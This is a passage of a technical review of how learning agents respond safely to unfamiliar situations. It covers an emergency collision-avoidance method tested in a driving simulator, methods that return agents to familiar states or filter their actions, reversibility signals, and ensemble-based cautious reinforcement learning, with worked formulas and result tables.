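Suppose the threshold is 35 and the fitted curve is 31 + 0.4t + 0.05t², where t counts steps from now. The predictions for steps 5, 6 and 7 are 34.25, 35.2 and 36.25. The first is still below the threshold, so there is no alarm yet. If the error follows this curve for one more step, the three predictions become 35.2, 36.25 and 37.4, and the alarm goes off, even though the current error is only about 31.5. Seven steps take 0.35 seconds, in which a car at 20 kilometers per hour covers almost 2 meters.

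### Experimenting during the emergency

After the alarm, the system takes control of the car for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. At each step it chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first sets the pedals, from full braking at 0 to full throttle at 1, and the second sets the steering, from full left to full right.

The system tries to minimize how fast the error grows,

ė_i = ẽ_i − ẽ_{i−1},

where ẽ_i is the error at step i after a filter has smoothed out some of the noise. Maguire and colleagues chose the growth rate because sometimes no action can reduce the error itself. If a car cannot steer around an obstacle, the obstacle fills more of the image as the car approaches. Braking slows this growth, and the error levels off when the car stops.

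The system can find out how its actions affect the growth rate only by acting. *Bayesian optimization* is designed for problems like this, where only a limited number of trials is practical. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of the unknown function and uses the model to choose the next trial.

Maguire and colleagues use a *Gaussian process* as the model. It treats the unknown growth rates for all possible actions as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the *kernel*, k(a, a′), sets how closely the rates for two actions are related. It is high for similar actions and low for very different ones, so a trial of hard braking is informative about slightly lighter braking but reveals little about full throttle. After n trials with measured rates y, the predicted rate for an action a and the variance of that prediction are

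μ(a) = k\* K⁻¹ y,

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k\* K⁻¹ k\*ᵀ.

Here k\* lists the kernel values between a and each action tried so far. The matrix K holds those for every pair of tried actions, with a small amount added on the diagonal to allow for noisy measurements. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured rates, in which the actions most similar to a usually count most. The variance is small near actions the car has tried and larger elsewhere.

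The system then picks the action with the lowest value of

μ(a) − √(β σ²(a)).

The exploration weight β controls how much the system favors uncertain actions. If β is zero, the system picks the action with the best predicted result. If β is large, it may pick an action with a worse predicted result because the true result could be much better.

To illustrate the search with invented numbers, suppose the car cannot steer and has only five pedal settings: 0 (full braking), 0.25, 0.5 (neither pedal), 0.75 and 1 (full throttle). The kernel is 1 for identical settings and halves with every 0.25 difference between them. The measurements have no noise, and β is 1.

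1. At the first step, every prediction is zero and equally uncertain, so the choice is arbitrary. The system picks 0.75, half throttle, and the error grows by 4.
2. Each prediction is now 4 times the kernel value, which gives 2 for full throttle, 1 for half braking and 0.5 for full braking. Full braking is also the most uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.99, so it has the lowest score, 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49. The system brakes fully, and the error grows by only 1.
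3. Full braking now has a predicted rate of 1 and no uncertainty. Half braking has a slightly worse prediction, 1.24, but a standard deviation of 0.85, so its score is 0.39. The system tries half braking. If β had fallen to zero, it would have kept braking fully.

In an emergency, exploration has to end quickly, so Maguire and colleagues set β to 0.07 − 0.0028t², where t is the number of steps since the system took control. β falls from 0.07 at the takeover to zero at t = 5, a quarter of a second later.

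The effect of an action also changes as the car moves, so old measurements become less relevant. Before each update, the system worsens every measured rate by a penalty of 6.15 ln τ + 0.1, where τ is the age of the measurement in steps. The penalty is 0.1 after one step, 4.4 after two and 14.3 after ten. Old results therefore look worse rather than more uncertain, which discourages the system from steering left again if that did nothing at first but would help now. Maguire and colleagues present both formulas as examples that engineers could tune.

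### Nine obstacles in a simulated town

The experiments used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each of nine scenarios, a stationary obstacle blocked the road at one of five places in a town. The simulator's autopilot drove the car with its collision avoidance switched off, so without the emergency system the car always crashed. Maguire and colleagues compared their search with a system that picked a random action at each step. The table shows the share of runs in which the car avoided a collision.

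| Obstacle | Search, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | Search, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 80% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Garbage container | 65% | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Motorcycle | 75% | 35% | 75% | 10% |
| Red car | 75% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Vending machine | 75% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
| Blue car, on a bend | 45% | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Cash machine, on a bend | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
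| Orange car, on a bend | 70% | 25% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Street sign, on a bend | 80% | 15% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% |

The search did better than random actions in every scenario and at both speeds, so its success was not just luck. Some of the individual differences are weak evidence, though, because most scenarios had only 20 runs. At 30 kilometers per hour, the search avoided the vending machine in 17 of 20 runs and random actions avoided it in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

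The average barely fell at the higher speed, which is surprising because a faster car has less time to respond. But the detector triggered the response only in the tests at 20 kilometers per hour. At 30, Maguire and colleagues triggered it by hand, at the same point for the search and for random actions. The results at 30 kilometers per hour therefore test only the response, not whether the detector would have triggered it in time.

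Measurements from the runs with the green car support the explanation that the search worked by limiting the error. The search made the error rise more slowly and level off at a lower value than random actions or no action did. Sometimes the car turned toward the next lane, the obstacle left the camera's view, and the error dropped.

The search did worst against the orange car on a bend, avoiding it in only 10 of 40 runs at 30 kilometers per hour. Maguire and colleagues explain that a car on a bend may need to steer much harder, depending on which side it passes on. At both bends, the car avoided the smaller obstacle more often than the wider one. The researchers also note that the detector reacted when the car was, on average, about 8 meters from the obstacle, which in some runs left too little room for a sensible maneuver to succeed.

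### Would full braking have worked better?

Random actions are an easy baseline to beat because they press the throttle about as often as the brake, and they would be a poor choice in an emergency. Maguire and colleagues did not test a fallback policy that brakes fully as soon as the alarm goes off. This policy would be a more useful comparison, and it needs no search, model or experience of the obstacle.

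A rough calculation suggests that full braking would have done well. With the friction coefficient of 0.8 used earlier for dry asphalt, a car needs about 2 meters to stop from 20 kilometers per hour and 4.4 meters from 30, so it should stop in time at either speed if it starts braking 8 meters from the obstacle. The margin may be smaller, because 8 meters is an average and some alarms came later. If the 8 meters is measured between the centers of two cars, only about 3.5 meters separate their bumpers, which is enough at 20 kilometers per hour but not at 30. Even so, full braking might well have beaten the search's 71% at 20 kilometers per hour.

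The same calculation casts doubt on the explanation for the failures on bends. A car that brakes hard enough to stop in time does not need to steer around anything. In at least some of these runs, the search may have failed because it did not converge on hard braking.

Maguire and colleagues wanted to show that an agent can find safe actions by limiting the reconstruction error, without knowing what the obstacle is or what it means for driving. They were not trying to build the best collision avoidance for cars. Full braking relies on the designers' knowledge that a stopped car is usually safe. The search started without that knowledge and still prevented most of the collisions.

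But a designer who has the knowledge will use it, so improvisation is useful mainly where the obvious fallback fails. A car with a truck close behind it might be better off swerving than stopping, and a drone in the air cannot simply stop its motors. None of the nine scenarios clearly required anything other than braking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that actions which limit the error also tend to prevent collisions with stationary objects, but it is not evidence that searching for such actions is better than following a simple rule.

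### Conditions that helped the search

Maguire and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each scenario, based on the errors they had observed during ordinary driving. The thresholds ranged from 29 at one bend to 38 at two other places. If the car used a single threshold for the whole town, 29 might cause false alarms on streets that the VAE copies less well, while 38 would delay the alarm at the bend. The VAE had trained on the same town, so the obstacle was the only new thing in view. An unfamiliar but harmless street could raise the error too.

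Maguire and colleagues also describe a more systematic way to choose the threshold. They fitted a probability distribution to the ordinary errors at the place with the green car and calculated that 99.5% of them should stay below 35.65, close to the threshold of 35 they had used. At 20 images per second, an ordinary error would still exceed this value about once every ten seconds on average. Requiring three high predictions in a row should prevent many of the resulting false alarms, but Maguire and colleagues do not report how many remained.

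False alarms are particularly harmful with this method because it responds to an alarm by experimenting. On an empty road, a false alarm could make the car swerve or accelerate for no reason. Experiments also use up time in a real emergency. Five steps of exploration take a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 kilometers per hour moves about 2 meters, a quarter of the distance that typically remained when the alarm came. If the first arbitrary choice is full throttle, the car covers even more of that distance.

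Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause say that methods like Bayesian optimization must provably avoid unsafe decisions when they run on real systems, and present a way to add this protection to existing algorithms. Safe versions of these methods usually need at least one action that engineers know is safe from the start. A car with such an action could take it in an emergency.

The search also attributes each change in the error to the action just taken, although the view depends on everything the car has done so far. Turning the wheel for a twentieth of a second hardly changes the image. If the car brakes and then turns left, the error may grow more slowly at the second step because of the braking, but the model will record this as a benefit of turning left.

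A moving obstacle would make this worse. If a pedestrian walked out of view, the error would fall whatever the car did, and the model would attribute the drop to the car's last action. The experiment could not reveal this problem because all nine obstacles stood still. It also left out dangers that look normal, such as clear ice, which might not trigger an alarm or produce any error for the system to minimize.

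Finally, the car had only two controls. With five settings each, they have 25 combinations, which 30 trials can cover reasonably well. A robot arm with seven joints has 78,125 combinations at the same resolution. The kernel reduces the number of trials needed because each trial also gives information about similar actions, but a 1.5-second search would still leave most of the possibilities unexplored.

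### Reflexes before and after the car

The emergency system was part of a larger US-funded project to build machines that keep learning after deployment. The project's final report, *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), describes an earlier version that played the Atari games Space Invaders and River Raid. It also used Bayesian optimization to find an escape, but it tested possible sequences of moves in a second copy of the game before making them. During early training, this reduced deaths by an average of 25% in Space Invaders and 41% in River Raid over three runs of each game. The second copy stood in for a predictor that the team had not managed to build. An agent in the hard version of the problem has no such copy of its world, so the car experiment was a much more relevant test.

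The project also tried to prepare escapes in advance. For each game, the team collected 1,000 moments when a player making random moves was about to lose a life, and used an evolutionary algorithm to find sequences of moves that would prevent the loss. The algorithm found good sequences quickly, possibly because the emergencies were easy. But the team had no reliable way to choose the right stored sequence in a new emergency, so they left the stored sequences out of their tests of the whole system.

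The team later combined the emergency system with ten other components, including methods for remembering old tasks. The combined system learned new driving tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, but this is little evidence of how well it handles emergencies. Pilly describes tests that removed some of the other components to measure their effect, and *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), which also covers the combined system, does not examine the effects of individual components. The team left the emergency system out of the final evaluation, which used a simple grid world, partly because the inputs were codes instead of images and partly because of "the lack of the braking response". The second reason suggests that braking was central to how the system worked in practice.

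*A-EMS*, a 2022 follow-up, uses the same principle, again in a driving simulator, but needs 30 to 80 data points. At the original 20 steps per second, 80 data points would take four seconds, in which a car at 20 kilometers per hour travels 22 meters. The alarm would have to come much earlier than the one at 8 meters.

Other researchers have studied agents that adapt after something unexpected happens, though usually with more time. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024), a robot follows a planner whose model does not account for a new feature of its surroundings. When the robot gets stuck, it uses reinforcement learning to find a way to finish, and it improves over many tasks. This works if being stuck is harmless and the robot can try again, but a car about to hit something has one attempt. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues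 that before researchers use methods for adapting deployed agents on real problems, they must measure more precisely how, and how much, an environment has changed.

Engineers who design emergency maneuvers for real cars tend to start with more knowledge of the danger or the vehicle. Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, used accident data to find the most common kinds of car-pedestrian collision, then designed their vehicle to avoid them. Velchev, Bertipaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data-Driven Reference Governor Design for Safe Evasive Manoeuvring*, also use Bayesian optimization, but combine it with model predictive control, which plans each maneuver by predicting how the vehicle will move. These approaches suit cases where engineers can describe the danger or predict the vehicle's motion, but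 an agent still needs a way to respond when they can do neither.

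## Does returning to familiar states keep an agent safe?

Like Maguire and colleagues' emergency system, several other methods are based on the assumption that familiar states are relatively safe. Some return an agent to the states its training covered after it has left them, and others try to keep it from leaving. Most of these methods learn in advance how actions change the agent's situation, so they do not have to learn this during an emergency.

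### Climbing back to the demonstrations

A cloned policy that drifts away from its demonstrations has no data on how to return. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) adds a recovery policy that moves a robot arm back toward the positions in its demonstrations.

The robot sees only camera images, so it needs a way to relate images to movements. Reichlin and colleagues train an encoder E that turns each image s into a point in three-dimensional space. If the gripper makes a movement a and the next image is s′, the point should shift by exactly a:

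E(s′) = E(s) + a.

Training minimizes ‖E(s′) − E(s) − a‖² over 1,741 recorded steps of the arm moving around its whole workspace. Each point E(s) then corresponds to a position of the gripper, and the direction from one point to another is a movement the robot can make.

Another network estimates ρ, the density of the demonstrated positions. The recovery policy follows the gradient of ρ, which is the direction in which the density rises fastest:

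π_R(s) = η ∇ρ(E(s)),

where η sets the size of the movement. The robot carries out a blend of the cloned policy π and the recovery policy,

w·π(s) + (1 − w)·π_R(s), with w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ρ + ε)/τ)).

The constants ε and τ determine where and how sharply control shifts. Near the demonstrations, w is close to 1 and the cloned policy dominates, but as the agent moves farther away, w falls and the recovery policy takes over.

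The published formulas probably differ from what the robot used. A normal distribution is almost flat far from its center. Its slope at five standard deviations is more than 30,000 times smaller than at one, so a robot that had strayed that far would hardly move. With the published constants (ε = 2 and τ = 0.5), w also could not fall below 0.98, because a density is never negative. Both problems disappear if ρ is the logarithm of the density, which can be negative and whose slope grows with distance from the center.

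In the main test, a real robot trained on 120 demonstrations had to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The table shows how often it completed this task and three variations.

| Test | Cloned policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and drop | 25% | 55% |
| The same, trained with actions one step out of time | 0% | 50% |
| The same, after someone displaced the gripper | 10% | 70% |
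| Push the cylinder to the target | 20% | 25% |

The first three gains are large, although the main test had only 20 runs. If the pushing test also had 20 runs, its gain amounts to one run.

The robot was in unfamiliar positions in these tests, but the scene was not new. The encoder works only while the robot's surroundings stay the same, apart from the cylinder. The density estimate uses the first image of each run to locate the cylinder, so it would not account for a hand that reached onto the table later. The equation for E is also a simple dynamics model, which assumes that every command moves the gripper by the intended amount. A similar assumption would fail for a car on ice.

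### Rewards for resembling the past

Sometimes an agent has to find its way back by trial and error. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that must complete a task in a single long attempt, without anyone resetting them. One example is a rescue robot that knew a building before a disaster and must now retrieve something from it.

Their method, QWALE, trains a classifier to estimate q(s), the probability that a state s came from the agent's earlier data rather than the current attempt. The agent keeps learning during the attempt, with the reward

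r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − q(s)).

The bonus is 2.3 for a state with q = 0.9 and 0.1 for one with q = 0.1. The classifier gives more weight to earlier states from which the agent expected high rewards, because merely resembling an earlier state is not enough to finish a task. The weight is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the expected future reward scaled to between 0 and 1, so the best states count about 2.7 times as much as the worst.

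Chen and colleagues tested QWALE in four simulations. A mug started in a new place, wind pushed a moving point off course, hurdles blocked a running robot, and a robot arm had to close both a microwave and a cabinet after practicing each separately. QWALE completed the task in 35 of 40 attempts, compared with 19 for ordinary reinforcement learning that continued from the same starting policy. Adding a novelty bonus from random network distillation to ordinary reinforcement learning lowered its successes to 15. A version of QWALE without the weights, which rewarded resemblance to all earlier states equally, succeeded 26 times, so familiarity alone helped.

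QWALE does not need a dynamics model, but it is slow. On average it took between 44,000 and 80,000 steps, and at 20 steps per second even 44,000 steps take 37 minutes. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, so their results are useful evidence about robots that get stuck but not about robots that might break something.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use familiarity as the whole reward. After each step, the agent receives

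r(s_t) = log p(s_t),

where p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has visited so far in the same episode. A state that resembles the recent past earns a high reward. The agent therefore does best if it reaches a situation that it can keep stable.

This reward led agents to behave sensibly in several simulations where things go wrong unless the agent prevents it. In the video game Tetris, where blocks pile up until the player loses, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without receiving the game's own reward. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty tended to do the opposite, and the novelty-seeking humanoid jumped off the cliff.

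But the agents learned this over many episodes in which they could lose or fall. An agent facing its first real cliff would need to have learned the skill already. Berseth and colleagues also expect the method to do poorly where little happens by itself, because an agent can keep its surroundings predictable by doing nothing useful. *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (Chen, 2020) added a similar reward to the ordinary one in two video games. This improved scores on new levels of BossFight, where the player dodges lasers, but left them about the same in CoinRun. Performance became poor when the added reward outweighed the game's own.

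### Filters that keep an agent from leaving

An agent does not need to return to familiar states if it never leaves them. The simplest way to keep it there is to forbid actions that have a low density in the training data, but *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the minimum density is 0.1 and a car comes to a fork. The left road starts with a density of 0.5 but leads only to places with a density of 0.01, while the right road has a density of 0.2 throughout. The rule allows the car to take either road, but if it goes left, every action will later be forbidden.

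A *Lyapunov density model* instead scores an action by the least familiar moment that must follow, assuming the agent chooses as well as possible afterward:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t of −log P(s_t, a_t),

where P is the density of the training data. In the example, G is 4.6 for the left road and 1.6 for the right. The limit is −log 0.1, or 2.3, so only the right road is allowed. Checking ordinary densities several steps ahead does not solve the problem in general. For any fixed number of steps, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the trap lies beyond them.

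If G is correct, every permitted action leaves at least one permitted action at the next step, so the agent can stay in familiar states forever. In practice, a neural network has to learn G from recorded transitions, and its errors weaken the guarantee. Kang and colleagues tested learned versions of G with a hopping robot, a moon lander and a simulated patient whose blood sugar the agent had to control. In all three, a planner limited by G earned more reward than planners limited by density or ensemble disagreement, or not limited at all. The hopping robot fell over when the limit was loose. When the limit was strict, the robot stayed in familiar states by standing still and never reached its target.

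Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, developed a filter that works from camera images. It learns a function B that is positive in familiar states and negative elsewhere, and allows an action only if

dB/dt ≥ −γ(B).

For example, let γ(B) be B/2. When B is 2, it may fall by at most 1 per second, and when B is 0.2, by at most 0.1 per second. At the boundary, where B is 0, it must not fall at all. If the policy's action would break this rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that obeys the rule.

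The filter needs a learned dynamics model to predict how each action will change B. The model is also used to generate the unsafe examples that the demonstrations lack. During training, the filter takes a recorded state, picks actions that the demonstrators were unlikely to choose there, and predicts the resulting states. These count as unsafe, even if the demonstrators avoided them for a harmless reason.

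In simulation, a robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle spent 46.7% of its time in a collision or out of bounds. With the filter, this fell to 0.3%. The filter also cut the time a car in a corridor spent touching the walls from 81% to 1.6%. The original controllers ignored obstacles and walls, which left a lot of room for improvement. Even so, a limit on ensemble disagreement made hardly any difference in the same tests. Castañeda and colleagues do not claim a guarantee, because they train B to satisfy the rule only at sampled points.

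All these predictions can fail where the agent needs them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car whose world model had no data from inside a dangerous area. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the real car continue.

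Their method, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure in itself. A classifier gives each state a safety margin ℓ, which is negative for known failures. UNISafe replaces it with

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where u measures the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble about the last transition, ε is a threshold set by conformal prediction and κ is a scaling constant. The new margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u exceeds ε. Like a Lyapunov density model, the filter then looks for the worst moment on the best available path. If the margin there is close to zero or negative, a fallback policy takes control.

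Seo and colleagues first tested this with a simulated car whose 1,000 training runs never entered the danger zone. The filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states. When they raised the threshold ε by 0.3, the share fell to 43%. In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

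| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter trained only on successes is the most relevant to an agent with no experience of danger. It prevented about a third of the failures, while UNISafe, which also learned from recorded failures, prevented about half. In another test, a real robot repeated 50 sequences of movements that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty, but the training data again included failures.

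### Is the familiar really safe?

The case for these methods depends on four premises, any of which can be false: the training record contains no harm, the policy is competent in familiar states, the way back to those states is safe, and the familiarity score reflects the state of the world rather than the camera's view.

Training data can include dangerous behavior that nobody noticed. Suppose a car learned from drivers who followed other vehicles too closely but happened never to crash. Short gaps would then be familiar, and a method that returns the car to familiar states could make it shorten a safe gap. Castañeda and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the demonstrations contain no state in which failure has occurred or become unavoidable. The demonstrator is responsible for ensuring this.

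The record does not have to be perfect, because familiar states only have to be safer than the alternatives. Years of operation without a serious accident are good evidence that common states are fairly safe, but weaker evidence about rare states and harms that nobody measured. Engineers can also remove bad runs or, as in QWALE, give them less weight, but only if a label or a reward identifies those runs.

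An agent can fail in familiar states too. A car that learned to drive to the end of the street instead of to the address will pass the right house even on an ordinary road, and returning it to the middle of its lane will not correct the goal. Even with recovery, Reichlin and colleagues' robot failed to complete the main task in 45% of runs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar state does not guarantee an accurate model or policy. Returning to familiar states still has a real advantage, because engineers can test a policy in those states before deployment, which they cannot do for situations nobody foresaw. But the tests would miss the car's wrong goal if every test address were at the end of the street.

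Returning to familiar states can be more dangerous than staying put. If someone pushes a robot arm behind a glass, the direction of rising density may lead straight through the glass, because the density reflects where the gripper has been before, not what is now in its way. Likewise, a car that has slid onto the shoulder of a motorway could cause a crash by steering directly back into its lane.

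The safest route may also pass through less familiar states first. In a simulated haunted house, Berseth and colleagues' agent had to search for doors in unfamiliar places to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter. It learned to do this only with an additional reward for exploration. A method that always moves toward more familiar, higher-density states could not take such a route.

Filters that look ahead can prevent an agent's own actions from taking it out of familiar states. They do not help when an outside event creates the unfamiliar situation, such as a mattress falling in front of a car. Seo and colleagues accordingly assume that the agent starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. Once the agent is outside familiar states, looking ahead requires predictions about states for which it has little data.

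The familiarity score may improve because a danger is out of view, even though it is still present. Turning can remove an obstacle from a car's camera image, as sometimes happened in Maguire and colleagues' experiment. Turning away is often the right response. But if the car turns until a cyclist is beside it and out of view, the image again shows an ordinary road, and the car may move back into its lane and hit the cyclist. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a robot's internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle and its model predicts a clear path.

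More cameras or memory would reduce this problem. Castañeda and colleagues' encoder combines each new image with its previous estimate of the state, so it could in principle keep track of an obstacle that has left the view. Neither would help an agent detect clear ice, which looks familiar from every angle. UNISafe could also miss ice, because it relies on ensemble disagreement.

The argument for returning to familiar states is strongest when an agent has drifted off course in an unchanged world. Its training data still describes its surroundings correctly, and the main difficulty is finding a safe route back. The argument is much weaker when the world has changed, because states that were safe during training may no longer be safe.

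### Actions that cannot be undone

Reversibility is a different safety signal from familiarity. An agent in an unfamiliar side street can usually turn around, but a robot that knocks over a vase cannot restore it, even in a familiar room. Judging reversibility normally takes some knowledge of physics, and Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that agents usually lack a good enough model for this.

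In *There Is No Turning Back* (a 2021 conference paper), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues train a network to predict which of two moments in the same recording came first. If a recording shows a vase both intact and broken, the intact vase always comes first, so the network can learn to predict the order with near certainty. A door may be open before it is closed or closed before it is open, so the network can do little better than chance. A confident prediction therefore suggests that something irreversible happened between the two moments. The recording already contains the correct order, so nobody has to label any event as dangerous.

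This signal could help an agent return to familiar states, because the agent could prefer actions it can undo while it is unsure where it is. The signal also distinguishes harmless novelty from lasting change better than a density score does. But the network learns from examples, so if no recording shows a vase or anything similar breaking, it can't reliably predict that the damage would be permanent.

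The network can also mistake a fixed order of events for irreversibility. If a delivery robot always visits the bakery before the school, the network may classify the trip between them as irreversible, although the robot could easily drive back. Irreversible actions also aren't always harmful. Making coffee permanently changes the beans, so a robot that avoided every irreversible action could not make coffee. And an action the agent can reverse may still cause lasting harm. A car that blocks an ambulance for a minute can back out of the way, but the delay may permanently harm the patient.

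*Learning to Undo* (2025) lists four practical weaknesses of the original method. For example, the method compares events only within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a longer way back. It also uses one threshold for all situations, which engineers must retune for each environment. The proposed replacement updates its estimate of reversibility as the agent acts and adds an explicit rollback step. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses reversibility to decide when an agent should request assistance, by having the agent check whether it has reached a state it cannot leave by itself.

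## Can an agent learn caution without being told what is safe?

Most of the responses described so far rely on a designer to judge what is safe, such as braking or staying in familiar states. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) looked for a method that doesn't need this judgment. Their agent learns from ordinary rewards in familiar situations and has to work out for itself which actions are cautious in a new one.

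In one approach, an ensemble of neural networks, called reward models, learns to predict the reward of each action from the same familiar data. The agent then chooses the policy that does best under the few most pessimistic networks. The networks' disagreement about a new situation directly changes the agent's choice of action, rather than raising an alarm as it would in a novelty detector.

### Four models and one guess

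Suppose an agent sees an unfamiliar image and can either guess what it shows or ask for help. Four reward models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.0 for guessing, and all four predict 0.25 for asking for help. The average prediction for guessing is 0.425, so an agent that relies on the average will guess. An agent that relies on the lowest prediction for each action will ask for help, because 0.25 is higher than 0.0.

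Intermediate settings average the lowest few values. The average of the two lowest is 0.05, which still favors help, and the average of the three lowest is 0.27, which narrowly favors guessing.

This way of judging a policy by the worst k of N sampled models comes from Chen and Bowling's *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*. The agent maximizes its average reward if k equals N, and considers almost only the worst case if k is 1 and N is large. For large N, the rule approximates a standard measure from finance, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes, starting from the worst. Chen and Bowling had medical decisions in mind, where the treatment that is best on average may harm a substantial minority of patients.

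The calculation is harder than the example suggests, because the policy itself determines which models are worst for it. Chen and Bowling therefore treat the problem as a game against an opponent who always picks the k least favorable models. They solve it with *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), a method for games with hidden information, such as poker. For a single decision, it works as follows:

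1. Start with a policy that chooses actions at random.
2. Draw N reward models and calculate what the current policy would earn under each.
3. Keep the k models under which it earns least, and average their predictions.
4. For each action, calculate how much more it would earn under this average than the current policy does. Add this amount, the *regret*, to the action's running total.
5. Make each action's probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero, and return to step 2.

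In the example, let k be 1 and N be 4. A policy that guesses half the time would earn 0.575, 0.175, 0.475 and 0.125 under the four models, so it does worst under the fourth. Under that model, asking for help earns 0.125 more than this policy and guessing earns 0.125 less, so the next policy always asks for help.

### Digits, clothes and letters

The first test used 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. For each image, the agent could choose one of ten digits, earning 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or take an eleventh action that always earned 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call the eleventh action asking for help, but they identified it to the agent only by number. They trained 2,000 networks so that each of 100 rounds could use 20 new ones, and then showed the agent images of clothing and letters.

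A greedy agent, which uses one network and picks the action with the highest prediction, asked for help with under 2% of the clothing images. At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, the agent asked for help with 29% of them when it computed one policy for all the clothing images, and 89% when it considered each image separately. For letters, it asked for help with 6% and 68%, respectively. At every setting, the agent still classified between 96.9% and 99.4% of the digits correctly, and even at the most cautious setting it asked for help with fewer than 3% of them.

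The gap between 29% and 89% arises because a network that assigns a low value to guessing on one image may assign a high value on another. Suppose one network values a guess at 0.9 for a boot and 0 for a shirt, and another has these values reversed. For each image alone, the worst case is 0, so the agent asks for help. For both images together, guessing earns an average of 0.45 under either network, which is more than the 0.25 for asking. An agent facing one dangerous situation is closer to the single-image test, but to be this cautious it has to compute a new policy after the situation appears.

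The agent's caution also depends on the reward for asking for help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised this reward to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help with nearly all the new images, but the most cautious agent's accuracy on single digits fell to 92.4%. At 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often. So the designers do not have to tell the agent which action is safe, but the reward they set still influences how often it takes that action.

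### Why the safe action stands out

Training usually favors networks with small weights. The help action always earns 0.25, so the simplest way to predict its reward is to ignore the image and output 0.25. All the networks tend to learn this, so they agree on the reward for help even when the image shows a boot. They have to use the image to predict the rewards of the other ten actions, and those predictions differ between networks when the image is unlike any in training.

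Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise to the training rewards, so that a network needed many examples to learn that help was always worth the same. When trained on only 1% of the digit images, agents with more cautious settings asked for help no more often than less cautious ones. With 10% of the images, they did ask more often, and the effect was even stronger than with the full set. An agent therefore needs enough ordinary experience to learn which rewards are dependable.

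But a reward that never varied in training may still vary elsewhere. If hard braking always brought the same small penalty on dry roads, the networks might all predict that same penalty on ice, where hard braking can start a slide.

In a second task, no action had a constant reward. The actions were numbered from 0 to 9, and action a earned a + 1 if it named the digit correctly and −(a + 2)/9 otherwise. Action 0 could earn 1 or lose 0.22, while action 9 could earn 10 or lose 1.22. If all ten digits are equally common, always choosing any one action earns −0.1 on average. The low-numbered actions are more cautious only because their possible losses are smaller. On clothing images, the cautious agents chose lower-numbered actions on average than the others did. A novelty detector with a fixed fallback would be hard to use here, because the designers would have to work out which action to fall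 back on.

A third task added a help action that earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 when it was not. On new images, the cautious agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead. Caution reduced performance more in this task. With help available, the most cautious agent classified only 84% of single digits correctly and asked for help with another 10%, while the agent that used the average classified 99% correctly.

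### Obstacles on the road and plants in the garden

The last experiment required planning. A car drove on a grid, along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. It could see two cells ahead but travel up to three per step. It earned a reward of 1 for each cell it moved forward, lost 2 for each ditch cell, and lost twice its speed if it hit an obstacle. At full speed, a step on the road therefore earned 3 if the way was clear and lost 3 if the car hit something. At speed 1, it earned 1 or lost 1.

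Obstacles appeared only in the ditches in the familiar world, but in the new one they could also appear on the road. The less cautious agents almost always drove at full speed, as they had learned to do. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalized the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the ditch to the road, and the more cautious agents gave these networks more weight.

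This is the most relevant result for agents that act over time, but the danger was not entirely new. The training data covered every possible transition in the familiar world, including collisions in the ditch, so it contained evidence that obstacles are harmful. The networks had to generalize from that evidence to another place. The experiment does not show what they would predict about an object that had never harmed the agent.

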